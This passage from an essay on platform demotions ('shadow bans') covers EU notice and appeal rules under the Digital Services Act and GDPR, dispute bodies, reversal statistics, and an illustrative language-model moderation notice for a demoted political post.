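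The account published 383 posts in July. X labelled two of them as possible spam and hid them from recommendations to people who did not follow the account. The report did not identify the two posts. X generated it on 8 August, so the author of a post labelled on 1 July would have waited more than five weeks to learn of the label. During the test, X offered the report only to some accounts that were at least a year old and had posted at least ten times in the previous month. It came as a data file meant for programmers.

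Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach* that in September X began telling authors about restrictions it imposes because of local law, including the country concerned. Authors can now distinguish a government's demand from X's own decision, which they could not do from a fall in views alone.

Under the Hood does not meet Article 17's requirements, and X does not present it as a statement of reasons. The sample report does not identify any posts, so authors cannot tell which ones received a label. It also does not cite a term of service or include a way to contest a label. Demotions that X applies without a label, as it can with some replies, do not appear in the report.

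Not telling authors which posts were demoted may be meant to make the system harder to exploit, as Roboin Blog suggests. But like keeping the prompt secret, it hinders ordinary authors more than spammers, who can publish ten versions of one message in a month and use the total to see whether they were demoted.

Other companies have offered more specific information about recommendations. In December 2022, Instagram extended its Account Status page so that professional accounts could check whether Instagram would recommend their posts to non-followers. In April 2024, TikTok announced that it would notify creators when it temporarily made their whole account harder to find, and would let them appeal. YouTube shows creators a status for each video, but it concerns their advertising income, not their reach. The companies may have changed these features since.

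A status page shows whether a post is eligible for recommendation, so it suits a cap on recommendations better than a gradual penalty. A post that loses 30 percent of its ranking score is still eligible, so its author could see a green tick despite the penalty.

Complaints about Meta's explanations continued into 2026. In May a law firm wrote to the company on behalf of two campaign groups and eleven organisations, many of them queer or feminist, that were affected by its account blocks. Waag Futurelab's *What's beyond the ban?* lists their demands, which included the rule behind each block and whether a person or a machine had made the decision. Article 17 already requires Meta to identify the rule and provide information about its use of automation. If Meta withheld this information, as the organisations claim, authors whose posts were only demoted have little reason to expect a better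 explanation.

### A model notice

In this example, a platform demotes hostile political posts scoring above 0.7, and Marta's post scored 0.8. The terms, dates and links in the following notice are invented.

> On 6 November we lowered the rank of your post beginning "If you voted for them" in feeds across the EU. The post is still on your profile, and we have not restricted your account. The reduction will end on 6 December. Section 4.2 of our terms limits the reach of posts that express contempt for people because of how they vote. You may criticise parties, politicians and policies as strongly as you like. We applied the rule because your post describes another party's voters as "what is wrong with this country". A language model found the post and made this decision. Nobody reported the post, and no person has reviewed it. In our last check, about four in ten posts that the model flagged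 did not break the rule. If you think we are wrong, you can ask for a review here. You can also take the decision to an independent dispute body or to court. This page explains how.

The law does not require companies to include the error rate or the sentence about what Marta may still write. With that sentence, she can keep her opinion and regain her reach. The error rate comes from the earlier example of a million posts, in which 59 percent of flags were correct at a threshold of 0.7. Few companies would volunteer such a figure, but an author who knows it can judge whether a review is worth the trouble.

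The notice leaves out the score, because 0.8 would mean nothing to Marta and would help someone testing variations of a post. It quotes the passage the platform objected to. A language model can write a fluent reason for almost any score, whether or not that reason produced the score. In Jia and colleagues' prompts, for example, the model gave its rating before its reason. Article 17 requires the platform to state the facts it relied on, so before publishing a generated reason, the platform should check that the quoted words appear in the post and fit the rule. If a model wrote the explanation, the notice should disclose that.

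Sending notices also makes a platform's mistakes harder to ignore. With the classifier in the earlier example, a threshold of 0.5 would send most notices to people who had not broken the rule. At 0.9, fewer than one in five would be wrong. A company that has to notify every demoted author will probably prefer the higher threshold, while one that hides its demotions can tolerate the lower one.

### Whether notice helps spammers and trolls

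Platforms object to notices mainly because they warn the people platforms most want to stop. A spammer who doesn't know about a shadow ban keeps posting to almost nobody. Once notified, he can open a new account or change his wording until the notices stop. A troll can publish the notice as proof of censorship and waste the staff's time by contesting every decision. Notices also cost money, especially for large platforms, which moderate millions of posts.

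The exception for deceptive commercial content reduces the burden of notifying authors. In *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG*, an expert opinion for the appeal in Mekić's data case, Irion, Leerssen and Metikos added up X's own figures for the Netherlands from October 2024 to March 2025. X took 4,532,028 actions under its terms, of which 4,415,694 concerned platform manipulation and spam. The rest come to about 640 a day, a manageable number of automated messages for a company of X's size. The burden could be higher, because X may not count every demotion and some spam falls outside the exception.

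Leerssen considers the exception narrow. It covers only deceptive spam, so a platform would have to judge whether each bulk advertisement was truthful. It also leaves out political spam, perhaps because lawmakers thought political speech too sensitive for secret penalties. The best argument against the present rule is that this omission would let a campaign that praised a candidate from many fake accounts learn from the notices which messages X had caught, without comparing view counts.

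The argument is much weaker for a single author. A notice like Marta's reveals the result of a decision but not the method behind it. Irion and colleagues made the same point about Guano and added that nobody would be surprised to learn that X monitors the word for child pornography. The Court of Appeal asked X for concrete evidence that disclosure would help people evade its systems, but X had none for most of the data.

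The court did accept one danger, that bots could exploit knowledge of how fast X's systems respond. It therefore let X withhold the exact times of automated actions and give only the day. A platform could likewise send notices in one batch at the end of each day, with a date but no time. The ruling is only partly reassuring, though, because it concerned old records about one user, while notices would give every author new results.

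For suspected networks, Leerssen suggests separating notice of a demotion from the full explanation and the right to appeal, so that authors would learn that the platform had reduced a post's reach even where giving reasons was too risky. An earlier EU law on platforms' dealings with businesses goes further and lets a platform withhold its reasons from users who repeatedly break the rules. The Digital Services Act ties notice, reasons and appeal together, so lawmakers would have to amend it to allow this. A bare notice would be a reasonable compromise for coordinated accounts, provided the platform had evidence of coordination beyond the posts' shared opinion. It would be a poor compromise for Marta, because she cannot contest a judgment about her words without knowing which words were at issue.

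Leerssen calls the case for secrecy speculative, because outsiders cannot check platforms' claims about evasion. In a country that does not require notices, a platform could test these claims by notifying a random half of the authors whose posts it demotes. It could then compare how often each half breaks the rule again, opens new accounts or rewrites the same insult to get past the model.

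## Appeals and correcting wrong demotions

A notice helps Marta only if she can get a wrong decision reversed while people might still read her post. In the EU she can complain to the platform, take the dispute to an independent body or sue. Many authors would have reason to try, because in the earlier example of a million posts, 41 percent of the posts flagged at a threshold of 0.7 did not break the rule.

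### The complaint to the platform

Article 20 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to accept complaints online, free of charge, for at least six months after they inform the author of a decision. It covers limits on a post's visibility as well as removals. The six months start with the notice, so an author the platform never notified can still complain.

If the complaint shows that the post does not break the rule, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Either way, it must give reasons and mention the other ways to contest the decision. According to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means".

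A language model may therefore demote Marta's post on its own, but a person must be involved in any decision to reject her complaint. The Act does not specify how much that person has to do. A platform could let the model draft every answer and have an employee approve hundreds an hour, which would involve a person but catch few mistakes.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which covers 23 large services, lists Article 20, on complaint handling, among the duties with the most negative audit opinions. The causes included delays and weak handling of disputes.

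### How often complaints succeed

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, or 30 percent of the 165 million that users appealed. The Commission mentions shadow bans among the decisions that users can contest, but it gives no separate figure for demotions, so the total doesn't show how often users appealed them or how often they won.

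The news site Electron Libre interprets the Commission's data less favorably, concluding that automated moderation has become stricter since the Act took effect. Both interpretations can be true, since a platform that makes more wrong decisions will also have more to reverse.

Platforms differ widely in how often they reverse decisions after a complaint. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiled the rates from official reports for the second half of 2025. TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2 percent of the complaints it decided, Snapchat in 11.8 percent and YouTube in 9.6 percent. The rate was 39.1 percent across the 45.3 million complaints for which very large platforms disclosed an outcome. That total is a poor guide to social media because it includes partial reversals and online shops such as SHEIN, which had a reversal rate of 93.5 percent. None of these figures separate demotions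 from other moderation decisions.

### Out-of-court bodies and courts

If the platform rejects her complaint, Marta can turn to a dispute settlement body that a national regulator has certified under Article 21. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that there are nine such bodies in eight EU countries. They charge users nothing or a nominal fee, and platforms cover the costs. Platforms must engage with them in good faith but do not have to follow their decisions. Few people use them. Maynard counted 14,989 disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided.

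Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives the most detailed results from a single appeals body. The centre covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, but not X. It checks whether a platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account. Marta could therefore win by showing that her post doesn't express contempt for voters, but probably not by arguing that a rule against contempt is a bad one. The table shows the centre's decisions between April 2025 and March 2026 in cases where it could review the content.

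| Subject of the dispute | Decisions after review | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| A post the platform removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| A reported post the platform left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| A suspended account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| A demoted post or account | No results yet | – |

The centre has accepted disputes about demotion only since March 2026. In 72 percent of all its decisions, the platform did not supply the content, and the centre found for the user by default, without establishing that the platform had misjudged the post. Users won 88 percent of all cases, compared with 59 percent of those in which the centre reviewed the content. Maynard found that the bodies together decided 85.5 percent of disputes against the platform, and defaults probably explain much of that figure too.

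This problem may be smaller in demotion disputes because the post is still online and reviewers can read it. But they will need the platform to confirm that it demoted the post and to tell them which rule it applied.

Even when a user wins an appeal to an outside dispute body, the platform often doesn't act on the decision. Eder and colleagues, who work for the dispute body User Rights and for a company that sells moderation software, report that TikTok handled content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90 percent of cases, while Meta did so in about 13 percent. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in cases from three campaign groups, and knows of only a handful that they carried out.

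Courts can issue binding orders, but they are slow. Mekić waited more than eight months for his ruling against X. He also asked the Dutch consumer and market regulator to act against X, and it refused in March 2025. Van Bruggen told parliament that the regulator may consider its help less necessary when a civil court already has the case.

### The data protection claim

An author in the EU can also invoke Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions that software makes alone when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still make such a decision if, for example, a contract with the person requires it. The person can then ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

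In Mekić's separate data case, the Amsterdam district court (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024) had to decide whether X's restriction was a decision of this kind. X argued that it was not, because people had set the parameters of the detection system. The judge replied that a person must take part in the decision to restrict the account, consider all the relevant information and have the power to change the result. By that reasoning, a language model's demotions are not human decisions if people only write its codebook or click "approve".

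The judge also found the effect on Mekić significant. He used the account to promote himself professionally, so losing reach affected his work. A suspected link to child abuse material could also have had serious consequences for him.

According to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*, the Ghent appeal court held in Vandendriessche's case against Meta that the removal of several of his messages did not affect him significantly, but that the shadow ban did, because it greatly reduced his reach. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Meta could not rely on the exception for contracts, because no person had taken part in the decision and Vandendriessche had no way to contest it.

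Marta, with 400 followers and one demoted post, would have a weaker case than Mekić, who had more than 20,000 followers, or Vandendriessche, who was a member of the European Parliament. The food bank could not use Article 22 at all, because the GDPR protects people, not organisations.

The judge in the Dutch case accepted that X could limit an account while it investigated, and the ruling did not forbid automated restrictions. But the judge found that X should have told Mekić when it imposed the restriction, and that it had to disclose the factors behind the decision in enough detail for him to understand and challenge it. He had no right to the algorithm itself. In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines on the content, timing and presentation of such explanations, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*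 (2026).

An author can also use the right of access to gather evidence for an appeal. Mekić used it to win access to most of X's log of the actions it took on his account.

### Where no such law applies

Outside the EU, most authors have only the appeal options that the platform chooses to offer. X lets authors appeal a public label saying that a post's visibility has been limited. Its policy sets no deadline, does not guarantee that a person will decide, and includes no reference to an outside body. An author whose post loses reach without a label has nothing to appeal. TikTok and Instagram have offered reviews to accounts they stopped recommending, but this does not help an author when a single post is moved down a feed.

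Even in the EU, Articles 20 and 21 generally do not bind platforms with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of up to €10 million. A small network that buys access to a language model can demote political posts without setting up a complaint system.

### Why a demotion is harder to appeal

A demotion is harder to notice than a removal. Compensation is also hard to claim, because the number of views the author lost is unknown. Mekić could calculate his loss in money because he paid for his account, but Leerssen points out that the ruling left open whether non-paying users can claim damages for lost visibility.

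Reach also fades while the appeal is under way. Suppose the audience a post has still to reach halves every six hours:

share of audience still to come = (1/2)^(hours since posting ÷ 6)

| The platform corrects the demotion after | Audience still to come |
|---|---|
| 6 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 6% |
| 48 hours | 0.4% |
| 5 days, the time X took in Mekić's case | About one millionth |
| 65 days, Appeals Centre Europe's average | Effectively none |

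If Marta's post would have had 1,000 views and the penalty removes 600 of them, a correction after 48 hours recovers about two of the lost views. If the audience instead halves only once a day, as it might for a video that a platform recommends for weeks, the same correction recovers a quarter of them, or 150. Resharing increases the loss, because readers who would have passed the post on in the first hours never saw it.

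A wrongly removed post loses its audience as quickly as a wrongly demoted one, but its author can protest or publish a new version immediately. Correcting a mistake helps more when the penalty applies to a whole account, because the correction protects everything the author posts afterwards.

### Remedies that restore something

Lifting the penalty is therefore rarely enough. The platform could rank the corrected post as if its author had just published it. This would suit the food bank's appeal for donations, but not a post urging people to vote tomorrow if the election has passed. In that case, the platform could rank the author's next few posts higher until they have gained roughly as many extra views as the demoted post lost. The boost would show readers some posts they would otherwise have missed, so it should be no larger than the original penalty.

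The platform should also delete the wrong flag from the author's record so it does not count against the next post. TikTok did something similar for a Romanian user after Appeals Centre Europe recommended restoring the post and removing the strike against the account.

During an election campaign, reviewers need to decide within hours. If a platform expects a flagged post to spread widely, it could have a person check the post before demoting it. It could also suspend the penalty while a complaint is pending, but then trolls would complain about every demotion to regain their reach when their posts would spread most. Allowing each account one suspended penalty at a time, and none after it loses a complaint, would limit this abuse.

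Staff time is the main constraint on appeals. At the 0.7 threshold, the earlier example produced 23,800 demotions per million posts. If users appealed 5 percent of these demotions and each review took three minutes, reviewers would need about 60 hours per million posts. A platform with 100 million posts a day would need roughly 750 reviewers working eight-hour days. It could start with the appeals where the most views are at stake, but it should reserve some capacity for small accounts so that users like Marta don't always wait behind politicians.

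Some mistakes come from the rule itself. Suppose a reviewer finds that the platform demoted a post because it quoted Marta's, even though the author was condemning what she wrote. Reversing that decision helps only that author, so the platform should also find other posts demoted in the same way, restore them without waiting for complaints, revise the model's instructions, and add the posts to its test set.

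Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms use the decisions of dispute bodies to adjust the thresholds of automated systems. Platforms would also need other evidence, because users complain about wrong demotions of their posts but not about their own hostile posts that the model missed. A platform that relied only on these complaints would keep raising its threshold.

### What the reviewer needs

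A reviewer can judge Marta's post only against the definition and exceptions in force when the platform demoted it. The reviewer also needs the thread and any quoted post, since these may show whether she was joking or condemning someone else's words. Other parts of the record help to explain a mistake:

- the score and the threshold, which show whether the post was a borderline case
- the model and prompt versions, which show whether a recent change caused the error
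- the size of the penalty and the time it began, which the platform needs in order to repair the loss.

Reviewers should read the post and reach a view before they open this record, because seeing a score of 0.8 may make them less willing to disagree. They shouldn't reverse a decision because the score was borderline or uphold it because the score was high. If a newer model scores Marta's post at 0.6, the platform learns something about its models, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the post expresses contempt for voters.

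The model's own explanation deserves even more caution, because it may not describe what produced the score. An explanation written after the score cannot have influenced it, while one written before can influence the score but may leave out other features of the post that also did.

A reviewer can learn more by changing the post and scoring it again. Suppose the explanation for one of the party-specific versions of Marta's post cites the phrase "what is wrong with this country". If removing that phrase leaves the score at 0.8, but swapping in the other party's name lowers it to 0.4, then the party's name affected the score and the explanation was misleading. Testing several such changes gives better evidence than testing one.

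### Why appeals cannot measure error

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the Act provides to a platform's own error rate. The rate is a poor substitute, because only some authors appeal, and they are not a random sample. In the example, the model demotes 14,000 posts correctly and 9,800 wrongly. The table compares two invented patterns of complaint, assuming that reviewers always decide correctly.

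| | Wronged authors complain more | Rule-breakers complain more |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly demoted authors who complain | 5% (490) | 2% (196) |
| Correctly demoted authors who complain | 1% (140) | 10% (1,400) |
| Complaints | 630 | 1,596 |
| Reversal rate | 78% | 12% |
| Demotions that were really wrong | 41% | 41% |

The same classifier appears terrible in one column and excellent in the other, so the gap between TikTok's reversal rate of 46.2 percent and YouTube's 9.6 percent does not show that TikTok made more mistakes. YouTube suspended users about 1.5 million times in the same half-year for filing manifestly unfounded complaints, which suggests that it receives many weak complaints or polices them strictly. Reversal rates also depend on how willing a company is to admit a mistake. If demotions were secret, users would file hardly any complaints, and a company could present that as evidence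 of accuracy.

Having people label random samples, as in the audit for viewpoint bias, avoids these problems. If 410 of 1,000 randomly chosen demoted posts did not meet the definition, about 41 percent of demotions would be wrong, give or take three points. The platform could also restore the reach of the 410 authors without any of them having to complain.

Appeals can still reveal mistakes that a sample this size would miss. If the model misread one Slovene idiom and wrongly demoted 20 posts out of 23,800, a sample of 1,000 would probably contain at most one of them, too few to show a pattern. Three appeals from Slovene speakers in the same week would be enough to make a reviewer investigate.
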